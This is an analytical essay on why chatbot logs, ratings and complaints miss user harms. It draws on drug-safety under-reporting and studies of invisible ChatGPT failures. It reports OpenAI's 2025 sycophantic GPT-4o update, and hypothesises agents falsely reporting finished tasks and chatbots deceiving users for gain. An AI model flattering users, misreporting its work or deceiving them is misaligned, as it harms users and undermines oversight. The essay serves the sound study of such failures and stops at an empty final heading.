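# Harms to AI users that usage logs and complaints do not reveal

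## What developers record about AI use, and what the records lack

Companies that offer AI chatbots to the public learn how their products affect users mostly from conversation logs, ratings, complaints, and data on who comes back. Learning from these records alone is called passive observation. It is cheap, covers everyone who uses the product, and catches many faults, but it misses harms that neither the user nor the company can recognise in the records. These harms range from a wrong answer about a medicine to a slow loss of the ability to work without help, and finding them takes methods that do not depend on complaints.

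In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a man who takes a statin for his cholesterol asks a chatbot whether he can also take the antibiotic a doctor has just prescribed. The chatbot says he can. But his antibiotic is one that slows the body's breakdown of some statins, including his, so the statin builds up and can damage muscle. He thanks the chatbot and closes the window. A week later his legs ache, and he blames the infection.

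### Five records of one conversation

The conversation log holds the user's question and thanks, the model's reply, the time and the model version. Nothing in it marks the reply as wrong. A pharmacist who read it would probably spot the mistake at once, but no company can have a pharmacist read every conversation about medicines.

The user may not rate the answer at all. If he does, he gives it a thumbs-up, since it was quick, clear and welcome. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a faulty update to ChatGPT, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that all went well, because it records how the answer struck the user at the time, and this user had only the answer itself to judge by. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's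 chatbot Claude, found above-average approval for conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions.

A user whose legs ache from two drugs he took after consulting a chatbot is unlikely to complain to the developer. He would have to realize that the drugs caused the pain, connect his decision to take them to the chatbot, and then take the trouble to write. Most people don't complete all three steps.

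Retention figures count how many users return. OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find the product useful. The man in our example comes back the next day with a question about his tax return, so he counts as a success. Had he ended up in hospital and stopped using the chatbot, the figures would have included him among the lapsed users without recording why he left. A lapse is also hard to interpret because, according to the same OpenAI page, less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

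The remaining option is an automated classifier, a program (now usually a language model) that labels conversations by type or by whether they contain a problem. It can read every conversation, which people cannot. But a classifier that looks for frustration, corrections or repeated questions will find none here and will count the user as satisfied. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) calls such a case an invisible failure, one in which something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of it. In its sample of older ChatGPT conversations, 79% of the failures were of this kind, according to labels from an AI model.

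A classifier could instead check the reply itself, but it would need more accurate drug information than the chatbot had. Potts and Sudhof had this advantage because they labelled the replies with a much more capable model than the ones that wrote them. They acknowledge that relying on this gap is a problem for anyone monitoring the newest models as they run. A company that already uses its best model to answer users has no better one to check the replies. It could connect the classifier to a drug database, but the useful information would then come from outside the records.

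### What is missing from all five

Usage logs lack ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the actual state of affairs, established independently of both the AI system and the user. A drug-interaction database supplies it, but more logs do not. If a chatbot gives the same wrong reply to ten thousand people with the same two prescriptions, and most of them thank it, the logs will make that reply look like one of the product's most reliable answers.

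The records also lack any evidence of what would have happened to the same user without the system, or with a different version of it. The log doesn't show whether, without the chatbot, the man would have asked a pharmacist, who would have warned him, or asked nobody and swallowed both pills anyway. In the second case, the chatbot's reply was just as wrong but changed little.

More data of the same kind does not settle whether AI use causes harm. Suppose a company finds that its heaviest users describe themselves as lonelier than its light users. Lonely people may seek out the chatbot, or heavy use may leave less time for friends. Data on ten times as many users would give a more precise estimate of the gap but would not show which explanation is right. Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem with their ratings, which covered over half a million interactions but did not show how the same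 users would have rated a different reply at the same point.

Finally, the records contain almost nothing about what happened to the user after the conversation. If someone asks a chatbot to write a message ending a friendship, sends it, and regrets it for a year, even a more detailed log of that session would not show the regret. Sharma and colleagues note that their counts of people who acted on distorted beliefs or sent messages they regretted are probably too low, because a user who regrets following the AI's guidance may never return to say so. They also examined each conversation separately to protect privacy. Linking a person's conversations over several months would reveal some outcomes, but only for people who come back and mention them.

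### Four groups of harm

The harms that matter here fall into four groups, and the groups owe their obscurity to different gaps in the records.

Factual errors that the user believes, like the one in the reply about the statin, stay hidden because the records contain no correct answer to compare with the reply. The user asked because he did not know the answer, and the company has not looked it up.

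Persuasive steering is any systematic shift in users' opinions or choices caused by how a system answers, whether or not anyone intended it. It is hard to detect because doing so depends on knowing what users would have thought or chosen if the system had answered differently. For example, a chatbot might answer questions about rent control with three arguments in favour and one against, all of them accurate, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. Users seldom write down their opinion before they ask, and even a user who reports a change of mind might have changed it because of a newspaper article. Detecting the shift requires comparing users with similar people who received a different answer or none.

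False reports come from agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, such as editing files or sending messages. For example, a bookkeeper tells an agent to enter 200 invoices into the accounts, and the agent reports that it has entered them all when the accounts contain only 180. The ground truth is again missing from the records, although somebody with a reason to check could find it in the accounting system in a minute. Better record-keeping helps most with this group. If the company keeps a list of the agent's actions, it can compare the report with the list and find claims that no action supports. Finding out whether the actions had the intended effect still requires inspecting the accounts.

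Slow harms build up over months of conversations that may each be good. They include emotional reliance and deskilling. Emotional reliance is depending on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it displaces other sources, or that the user is distressed when the chatbot is unavailable. Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with assistance. If a student gets sound help with every essay for a year, the company's records will show good conversations and steady use. To tell whether the student had lost skill, the company would need to know how the student writes alone at the end of that year, and how the same student would have written without the help.

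Whether losing a skill is a harm is debatable. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars after getting GPS, which they do not consider disempowering. In their view, the loss matters when the skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, or to judging and acting by one's own values.

### Harm, error and acting against the user

A harm leaves the user worse off, while an error is a false answer or report. Either often occurs without the other. A pharmacist may catch the mistake about the statin before the man takes any pills, and the student who had a year of sound help may be worse off without having received a wrong answer.

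Acting against the user is something else again. It concerns why the system behaved as it did, and the log is a poor guide to that. The reply that the two drugs are safe together could have at least three different origins:

- The model may simply have got it wrong, because its training left it with poor information about this pair of drugs. This is an honest mistake.
- The man may have written that he really hoped he could take both, and training may have given the model a tendency to agree with people. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy when it comes at the expense of accuracy or good advice.
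- The system may have had the correct answer available and given the wrong one because misleading him served some end, such as a sale. This would be deliberate deception.

All three can produce the same words on the screen, the same thanks and the same thumbs-up.

Sycophancy is an awkward case because it can arise without anyone wanting it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. Training for the update had included an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not set out to mislead its customers, and nothing in its account suggests that the model was pursuing a goal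 of its own. Still, the model systematically put approval ahead of good advice, and it seems reasonable to say that this works against users' interests in a way that a gap in a model's information about drugs does not.

To tell the three origins apart, an investigator has to run the system again, for example by repeating the question about the two drugs without the hopeful remark. If the warning now appears, the tendency to please probably caused the omission. If the answer stays wrong however the question is worded, a plain mistake becomes more likely. Deception is the hardest to establish, because the investigator would have to show that the system gives the correct answer in other settings and withholds it where doing so brings some advantage. The log of the original conversation contains none of these comparisons, so a count of recorded harms, high or low, is weak evidence of how often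 systems act against their users.

### What trials and audits add

A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance. With enough participants, the groups will be similar in age, health, mood and even traits that nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the condition. The trial therefore supplies the counterfactual for the group as a whole, though not for any one person. It can also supply the aftermath if researchers return to participants later to question or test them.

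According to OpenAI, a team from the MIT Media Lab ran a trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT over four weeks. The team studied how features such as the model's personality, and different types of use, affected what participants reported about their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Chat logs do not systematically record such reports. Because the trial compared different ways of using ChatGPT, it is less informative about how participants would have fared over those four weeks without it.

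Developers run their own randomised trials, known as A/B tests, in which two groups of users receive different versions of a product, but these trials can mislead if they measure the wrong outcome. OpenAI ran one before releasing its April 2025 update. It looked at thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. The test had a sound comparison group, but it measured proxy metrics, which are easily recorded quantities that stand in for the outcome that matters, and an over-agreeable model does well on those. Passive observation did reveal the problem, though the change in behaviour was conspicuous. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the release, saw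 that something was wrong, and began to withdraw the update the following day.

Investigators can instead establish ground truth with an audit study, in which they put prepared queries to a system and score its answers against a known standard. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) examined a problem close to that of the man with the statin. In September 2025, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients at a Turkish hospital and asked it to report only the interactions it would class as major or contraindicated. They compared its reports with those of UpToDate, a reference service with a drug-interaction checker.

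By UpToDate's standard, GPT-5 mostly erred by warning too much. Of its 726 warnings, 349 were for combinations with no interaction listed in UpToDate, and only 80 were for combinations in UpToDate's two most serious categories. But GPT-5 also missed 25 interactions for which UpToDate advises doctors to consider changing the treatment, the same kind of miss that the man with the statin encountered. The study's headline accuracy of 65.5% measures only how often GPT-5 and UpToDate chose the same one of the two top grades for patients in whom UpToDate had found a serious interaction. The patient-level figures also call for some caution, because the paper reports a median of zero interactions per patient under UpToDate but counts 84 of the 101 patients as having at least one serious interaction. Both can be true only if the team counted differently in the two places.

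Ceylan and colleagues treat UpToDate as a comparator, not as a definitive list of drug interactions, so the standard itself is open to question. The study also did not track what happened to anyone who relied on GPT-5's answers. The researchers prompted the model to act as a clinical pharmacologist advising an intensive-care doctor, and a layperson who casually asks about two pills may well get a different answer.

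## How a harm becomes a report, and what an absence of reports proves

A developer counts a harm to a user only if the user notices it, attributes it to the AI system, and reports it, and the developer then files the report under the right heading. The harm to the man taking the statin went uncounted because he attributed his aching legs to the infection.

Sociologists of law have long described a similar path from injury to lawsuit. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, an article by Felstiner, Abel and Sarat from around 1980, divides it into naming, blaming and claiming. A person perceives an injury, holds somebody responsible, and asks them for a remedy. The article describes every stage as subjective and unstable, which suggests that two people with the same injury may stop at different stages.

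The steps combine by multiplication:

recorded rate = true rate × P(noticed | harmed) × P(attributed | noticed) × P(reported | attributed) × P(correctly classified | reported)

Each P is a conditional probability. For instance, P(attributed | noticed) is the share of noticed harms that users blame on the system. The product of all four is the detection probability, the chance that a harmful event produces a recorded and correctly classified report. If each were 50%, one harm in sixteen would be counted.

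Complaint files also contain false alarms, which the formula leaves out. Even professionals who can examine the patient find it hard to judge whether a treatment caused a harm. *GLP-1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* (Ueda, 2026), a review of a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, describes a trial in which investigators attributed five deaths to the treatment without knowing who was taking the drug and who was taking a placebo. Three of the five patients had been taking the placebo.

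### An illustrative million conversations

The figures in this example are invented, apart from one borrowed percentage. A chatbot holds 1,000,000 conversations. In 2% of them it makes a factual error that the user believes, and in 0.1% it is openly rude. For simplicity, users who notice either problem always blame the chatbot, and the company always classifies their reports correctly.

Users at first believe 20,000 errors. They later notice 12% of them, roughly the share of failures that drew an overt reaction in Potts and Sudhof's sample. They report 5% of the 2,400 errors they notice, which produces 120 reports. Users notice 95% of the 1,000 rude replies and report 20% of those they notice, which produces 190 reports. A company that ranked its problems by complaints would therefore put rudeness first, although the believed errors are twenty times as common.

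Trends can mislead in the same way, because reports can fall while errors rise. Suppose a new version of the chatbot makes twice as many errors but words them more plausibly, so users notice 4% of them instead of 12%. The number of reports the company receives would fall by a third, from 120 to 80.

### The argument from few complaints

The absence of widespread complaints is reasonable evidence that AI systems rarely work against their users in conspicuous ways, such as the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update. ChatGPT alone handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to a figure that Potts and Sudhof cite. With so much use, frequent harms of this kind would probably prompt many complaints.

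Under Bayes' rule, an observation favours one hypothesis over another by the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. Suppose a million conversations have produced no reports of a certain harm, and the two hypotheses are that the harm occurs in 2% of conversations or in 0.1%. If harmful events are independent, the probability of receiving no reports is very nearly e⁻ᵐ, where m is the expected number of reports.

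With a detection probability of 1 in 100,000, the company should expect 0.2 reports at the higher rate and 0.01 at the lower. The probability of zero reports is then about 82% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower. The ratio is about 1.2 to 1, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should raise the probability of the lower one only from 50% to 55%. The table repeats the calculation for higher detection probabilities. Its last column gives the highest true rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of no reports from a million conversations.

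| Detection probability | Reports to expect at a true rate of 2% | Reports to expect at a true rate of 0.1% | How far zero reports favours the lower rate | Highest true rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1.2 to 1 | 30% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 0.1 | 6.7 to 1 | 3% |
| 0.6% (the believed errors above) | 120 | 6 | over 10⁴⁹ to 1 | 0.05% |

At 0.6%, an absence of reports almost rules out the higher rate. But even the lower rate should produce about six reports, with only about a 1 in 400 chance of producing none. A company that received no reports should check that its complaint form works before treating the result as good news.

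An absence of reports is strong evidence that a harm is rare when people tend to notice it, blame the system and report it, as with rudeness, but weak evidence when few people would trace the harm to a chatbot. If a harm has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being reported, having no reports is compatible with the harm occurring in almost a third of all conversations.

More conversations would help if the company knew the detection probability. If that probability were 1 in 100,000, a billion conversations should yield 200 reports at a harm rate of 2% and ten at a rate of 0.1%, so an absence of reports would be strong evidence against both rates. But the company's records reveal only the true rate multiplied by the detection probability. A harm that occurs in 2% of conversations and has a detection probability of 0.6% produces 120 reports per million conversations, and so does a harm that occurs in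 0.1% and has a detection probability of 12%. Collecting more complaints cannot distinguish these cases, so the company needs a count of the harm that does not depend on users reporting it.

### Detection probabilities in medicine

Drug safety researchers have made such counts for decades. After a drug reaches the market, regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers submit when they suspect a drug has caused a reaction. To find out how many reactions go unreported, researchers monitor a group of patients intensively, count the reactions, and check how many reached the reporting system.

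Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) collected 37 studies of under-reporting from 12 countries. The median study found that 94% of reactions went unreported, a detection probability of 6%. In 19 studies of particular drugs paired with particular serious reactions, the median was still 85%. These figures may understate under-reporting, because a reaction that the studies' own intensive monitoring also missed is not counted as unreported.

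Even reactions that are almost impossible to overlook can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening condition, usually caused by a drug, in which the skin comes away in sheets. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review article, describes a Canadian study that found 674 episodes over six years, of which 4% had reached the national monitoring programme.

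Other studies show at which step cases are lost. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed health professionals, 55 of whom had never reported a reaction. Of these, 78% said they would have reported one if they had recognised it. An easier form would have done little for them, since by their own account they had not recognised any reaction to report. Among the 77 who had reported at least once, only 51% had always reported the reactions they became aware of, so in this group some cases were also lost after being recognised.

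The findings for patients are similar. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, reviewed 13 studies. The most common reason for not reporting, found in ten of them, was ignorance. Patients did not recognise a reaction, or did not know that they could or should report it. Six studies found complacency, mostly the belief that only safe drugs reach the market. Six found lethargy, the review's term for patients forgetting to report or thinking that it took too much time.

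Harm can also go unrecorded because staff do not classify it as harm. The inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services had identified harm to hospital patients in an earlier review, and it asked the hospitals whether their own systems contained the same events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the omissions to staff not considering the event to be harm. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of the 266 events were absent from the hospitals' systems, and that investigators could not tell whether another 16% were included. Staff had not regarded 46% of the missed events as harm.

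HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that the hospitals should then have reported 15 of the captured events to outside authorities, but reported only five.

AI developers are in some respects better placed than drug regulators, because they have the full text of what their system told the user. But a chatbot user usually has no doctor or nurse who might connect a harm to the chatbot. For most of these harms, there is also no equivalent of the intensively monitored hospital ward, where someone counts adverse events whether or not anyone complains.

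Proposals for better AI reporting would improve only some of the steps in this process. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI, modeled on systems in medicine and transport, with reports from people who volunteer them or are legally required to make them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes a mechanism that would collect reports from users of a particular system and combine them into an evaluation. Such schemes could make people more likely to report and reports easier to classify, and pooling reports might reveal a pattern that no single user can see, but each report would still have to come from someone who believes that the system has harmed them.

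Public incident collections show the resulting bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving AI and children from three public repositories, which draw mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory sources. It warns that the method favours acute and socially alarming events. Dependence and subtle persuasion seldom produce a single event to report, so the collection probably under-counts them. Every case reached the repositories through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none contains a child's own account.

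### Eighty million users and a quiet reporting system

When a product adds to a harm that is already common, the added harm can be hard to notice. The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks. Over 80 million people took it between May 1999 and September 2004 (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data*). Many of them were elderly people with arthritis. Heart attacks are common at that age, so a doctor whose 74-year-old patient had one had little reason to suspect the painkiller.

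In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (2018), Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues reconstructed what the World Health Organization's global database of spontaneous reports would have shown each quarter. The link between rofecoxib and heart attacks crossed the usual statistical threshold for a warning only in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. The database eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib. About 93% were of heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but that people reported only after the risk had become public, because the publicity made them connect the heart attacks with the drug.

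The exact timing of the warning is somewhat uncertain. Patadia and colleagues list search terms for acute and silent heart attacks but not for plain "myocardial infarction", a separate code in the same dictionary. If doctors used that code, the warning might have appeared earlier, and missing it would be a failure of classification, the last link in the chain.

When Merck withdrew Vioxx, its research head, Peter Kim, told analysts that the worldwide reporting system "has not turned up anything that was of concern to us". Pink Sheet's *Limitations Of FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System Highlighted By Vioxx* (2004) quotes both Kim and Steven Galson, then acting head of drug evaluation at the US Food and Drug Administration, who said that for a condition as common as heart disease, it was almost impossible to pick out the cases a drug had caused. Kim may have described the reports accurately,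 but if Galson was right, they were no evidence of safety, because they would have looked much the same whether or not Vioxx caused heart disease.

A randomised trial had forced the withdrawal of rofecoxib. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 2,586 patients to the drug or a placebo to test whether rofecoxib prevents new growths in the bowel. An outside committee that did not know who had taken which confirmed heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. Per year of follow-up, the rate on the drug was 1.92 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. Reports from a market of 80 million users, which had no proper comparison group, had not forced the withdrawal.

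Moslemzadeh and colleagues apply the trial's excess of 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients to all users and arrive at a possible 1.3 million additional cardiovascular events worldwide. The figure is crude because it assumes that everyone who took the drug had the same excess risk as patients in a long trial.

Trial results also need interpretation. An earlier trial, VIGOR, had compared rofecoxib with another painkiller, naproxen, and found heart attacks in 0.5% and 0.1% of patients respectively. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference could have meant that naproxen protected the heart, and for a time this was the accepted explanation. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* pooled the available trials in order of date and put the relative risk of a heart attack at 2.30 by the end of 2000. In the pooled observational studies, naproxen's protective effect was far too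 small to explain the difference in VIGOR.

Health records could also have revealed the harm, because they include heart attacks whether or not anybody suspects a drug. Patadia and colleagues examined records covering 30 million people in four European countries and found that a strong association between rofecoxib and heart attacks was detectable as early as 2000, although their method did not correct for other differences between people who took the drug and people who did not. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British general practice records to compare each patient's rofecoxib use shortly before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier months. They found that a signal was detectable within two years of the drug's launch. Both teams knew which drug and which harm to look for, an advantage nobody had in 1999. A chatbot developer could use this approach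 only by linking its logs to outcomes that somebody else had recorded.

Spontaneous reports are still useful for some harms. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a methodological review, describes them as adequate for rare conditions that doctors strongly associate with drugs, and recommends healthcare databases for events that are common anyway, such as heart disease and cancer. A chatbot's bizarre threat to a user resembles the rare condition. Loneliness, poor decisions and weak essays resemble heart disease, because all three were common before chatbots existed.

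### Why no single correction factor works

A developer cannot reliably estimate the true number of harms by multiplying its complaints by a fixed factor, because the share of harms that go unreported varies. If 94% go unreported, the factor is about 17. But in the middle half of the studies that Hazell and Shakir collected, the unreported share ranges from 82% to 98%, so the factor ranges from under 6 to 50. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) matched British spontaneous reports with hospital admissions for 20 types of drug reaction. The number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of admissions, depending on the reaction, so a factor that is right for one reaction can be badly wrong for another.

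The links in the chain also depend on one another, because a single trait of the user, most obviously trust, can affect several of them. A user who trusts a chatbot acts on more of its advice without checking, and so may suffer more harm from its mistakes. The same user is less likely to notice a mistake, to blame the chatbot when something goes wrong, or to complain. Costa and colleagues' finding on complacency is consistent with this, since a patient who believes that only safe drugs reach the market has little reason to suspect one or to report it.

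Another invented example, which leaves out attribution and classification, shows the effect. Bad advice harms 2,000 users, half of them sceptical and half trusting. The sceptics notice 40% of the harms and report 40% of those, which makes 160 reports. The trusting users notice 4% and report 4% of those, which makes one or two. The company surveys both groups and finds that users on average notice 22% of harms and report 22% of those they notice. It multiplies the two averages and concludes that about 4.8% of harms are reported. From the roughly 162 reports it received, it therefore estimates that there were over 3,300 harms, when there were 2,000.

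The formula is still correct, because its probabilities are conditional. The people who notice a harm are mostly sceptics, and they report 37% of what they notice. The company's mistake was to multiply averages over all users, even though largely the same people notice harms and report them.

If the product gains a reputation for reliability, and 1,800 of the 2,000 harmed users now trust it, complaints fall from about 162 to 35 while the number of harms stays the same. A company that applied last year's correction factor would conclude that harms had fallen by almost four-fifths. Publicity can increase reports, as it did with rofecoxib, when many people reported heart attacks that had happened years earlier.

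A developer can measure the detection probability for one kind of harm. It could draw a random sample of conversations about medicines, check the replies against a drug database, and count how many users who received a wrong reply had complained. The result would apply only to drug advice and to the people using the product at that time, and only while their trust in it stayed roughly the same. It would not help much in estimating how often the chatbot shifts users' opinions.

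### Whether a hidden harm can be disproved

One objection to the view that an absence of complaints proves little is that it makes claims of harm unfalsifiable. If users do not notice a harm and developers cannot see it, no complaint record could count as evidence against it. Someone could allege any harm, however common, and treat the lack of evidence as a sign of how well hidden it is. A company would be right to ignore a claim that no observation could contradict.

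Some claims of undetected harm cannot be tested, but other tests may reveal a harm that ordinary records miss. Rofecoxib's effect on the heart was nearly invisible in spontaneous reports, yet anyone who suspected it could predict that patients on the drug would have more heart attacks than patients on a placebo, and that prediction could have failed. Claims about chatbots should also make predictions that could fail. Someone who claims that an assistant gives dangerous drug advice should expect an audit against a reference database to find errors. Someone who claims that it erodes writing skill should expect regular users to write worse unaided than similar people randomly assigned not to use it. If a good test finds no such difference, the claim should lose credibility, and a proponent who answers every negative result by saying that the harm must lie deeper should no longer be taken seriously.

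The claim should also stay the same while people test it. Ueda describes how it shifted in research on the diabetes and weight-loss drugs. The drugs had caused a particular kind of thyroid tumour in rodents, one that accounts for only 1% to 2% of human thyroid cancers. A 2011 study of spontaneous reports looked at thyroid cancer as a whole, and much of the later research did the same, although the biological reason for concern did not clearly extend to other types. The larger and better-designed cohort studies have generally found no increased risk, while results from pooled trials remain inconsistent. A suspicion that keeps expanding to cover new outcomes is hard to rule out. Somebody who suspects a chatbot of steering opinions should likewise say which opinions, in which direction and by how much before looking at the results.

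No developer can test for every imaginable harm, so developers need a reason to test for some first. Ueda suggests using evidence about mechanisms to judge how plausible a harm is before the clinical results come in, and the same idea easily applies to AI. We already know how training on users' approval can produce flattery, so hidden damage to users' judgement is a better candidate for a trial than a harm with no known cause.

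The claim that a system is benign has to meet the same standard. Anyone who makes that claim should be able to name a result that would change their mind, and their test must have had a fair chance of producing that result. In the trial that led to rofecoxib's withdrawal, the rates of heart attack and stroke in the two groups were similar for the first 18 months. A one-year version of the trial would probably have found no difference, which would have been poor evidence that the drug was safe to take for three years.

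## What reading the transcripts can recover

To count failures without relying on complaints, a company can start by reviewing its stored conversations. A person, or more likely a language model, reads them and looks for problems the users did not mention. Two large studies that did this got very different results, mostly because they counted different things. One found a failure in most conversations, while the other found each kind of severe problem in fewer than one in a thousand.

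### Rereading 100,000 ChatGPT conversations

Potts and Sudhof took their sample from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT, then running mainly on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, in exchange for permission to publish their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof kept the English conversations, removed explicit conversations, adversarial ones and immediate refusals, and drew 100,000 of the rest at random.

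Language models labelled the sample in two stages. First, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) checked each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error or a user expressing frustration. Opus 4.6 then used a short report of those signals, without the conversation, to judge whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had shown any sign of the failure.

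This method classified 62,557 conversations as failed. In 12% of them, the user reacted to the problem, for instance by correcting the chatbot, and 79% were invisible failures. The other 9% were mixed, with the user objecting to one problem and missing another. A monitor that searched only for complaints and corrections would have found about a fifth of the failed conversations.

The most common type of failure was the "walkaway", in which the conversation stops without explanation before the user's goal is met. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot gives a competent answer to a question the user did not mean to ask. In a "confidence trap", the chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it, as the man with the statin did. Each of these types alone outnumbered the visible failures. Many such failures do little damage, however. Silent mismatches were especially common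 in creative writing, where one might be a poem in the wrong mood. The 63% is therefore closer to a rate of unsatisfactory conversations than to a rate of harm.

The 79% also needs care because in 63% of the sampled conversations the user sent only one message and so had no chance to object later. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible, which is the more informative figure for users who could object. Potts and Sudhof deny that one-message conversations account for most of the invisible failures, but their own percentages suggest otherwise. If nearly all failures in one-message conversations count as invisible, and half of those in longer ones do, the overall share can reach 79% only if most of the invisible failures come from one-message conversations.

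Because the WildChat models are old, Potts and Sudhof also had four newer ones (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) answer 2,000 of the one-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the new ones. Sonnet 4.6 almost never stalled or drifted off topic, but it still made an unstated assumption about what the user wanted in 10% of cases, compared with 15.8% for the original replies. It gave more than the user had asked for in 27.9% of cases, up from 17.2%.

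Potts and Sudhof report that the failures that remained in the re-run were still overwhelmingly invisible, and they treat this as a sign that the pattern persists in newer models. But this result was almost inevitable, because no user saw the new replies and so nobody could object to them.

### How far to trust the labels

Nobody checked these labels against independently established answers. The main evidence for them is that two models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, assigned the same failure category to 94% of a sample of 10,000 conversations when both worked from the signal reports. Agreement was 86% when they worked from the conversations themselves. They agreed only 49% of the time on whether a conversation was a walkaway.

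The second-stage models may have agreed more partly because both were given the same summary. The first-stage models often disagreed about whether the chatbot had said anything false. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for the signal that marks a factual error. The second-stage models had a kappa of 0.92 for the confidence trap, a label that depends heavily on such errors.

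The walkaway label is a particular concern because satisfied users also leave without saying anything, so the label depends on a model's judgement that the last reply fell short. It is also the most common label in the study.

Another weakness of the re-run is that Opus 4.6 judged its own replies and those of Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family, so it no longer had the large capability advantage it had over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of the drop from 41.7% may come from errors it could not detect. GPT-5.4's signals reduce this problem but do not remove it, since models from different companies can make the same mistake.

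Both authors are affiliated with the company Bigspin AI and recommend their failure types for monitoring AI products, so they may have a commercial interest in failures being common and hard to see. They have published their code and data, so a sceptic could relabel the conversations.

Automated review can also miss problems that human reviewers find. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's built-in quality check caught two of nine recurring problems that human reviewers had found in one batch of conversations, and none of 23 confirmed defects in a larger batch. It missed all 23 mostly because it was set up incorrectly. It marked a conversation as failed only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule, and ignored the scores from the language model judging quality.

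That model wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs in 220 conversations, and 114 of them concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. But its scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and it filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice. It used the same heading for a type of conversation in which the customer mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The study is small, company staff wrote it, and a test program generated the conversations. Still, the mistake is easy to repeat, because any company that has a model label its logs must choose the labels beforehand.

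### Which users object

Users differ greatly in how often they react to a failure. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) applied the same failure labels to WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and had Sonnet 4.5 grade each user's skill with AI. They removed two large blocks of unusual traffic, which left about 21,000 conversations for their main results. Failures occurred in 24% of conversations with minimally skilled users and 64% of conversations with highly skilled users, who brought harder tasks. The share of those failures that were invisible was 85.6% for minimally skilled users and only 22.1% for highly skilled users.

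Multiplying these percentages brings the two groups closer together on invisible failures, with about 21 per 100 conversations for the least skilled users and about 14 for the most skilled. The groups differ much more in visible failures, with about 3 per 100 conversations for the least skilled and 38 for the most skilled. A company that learns from corrections therefore gets about thirteen times as much information per conversation from its most skilled users as from its least skilled.

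This result comes partly from how skill was graded. Sonnet 4.5 counted refining the chatbot's answers as evidence of skill and passive acceptance as evidence against it, so people who object will tend to score as skilled. Skill still predicted visible failure after Potts and Sudhof controlled for task difficulty and conversation length, but those controls cannot separate two measures of much the same behaviour. An unskilled user may also notice a failure and give up.

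### Distorted judgement in Claude conversations

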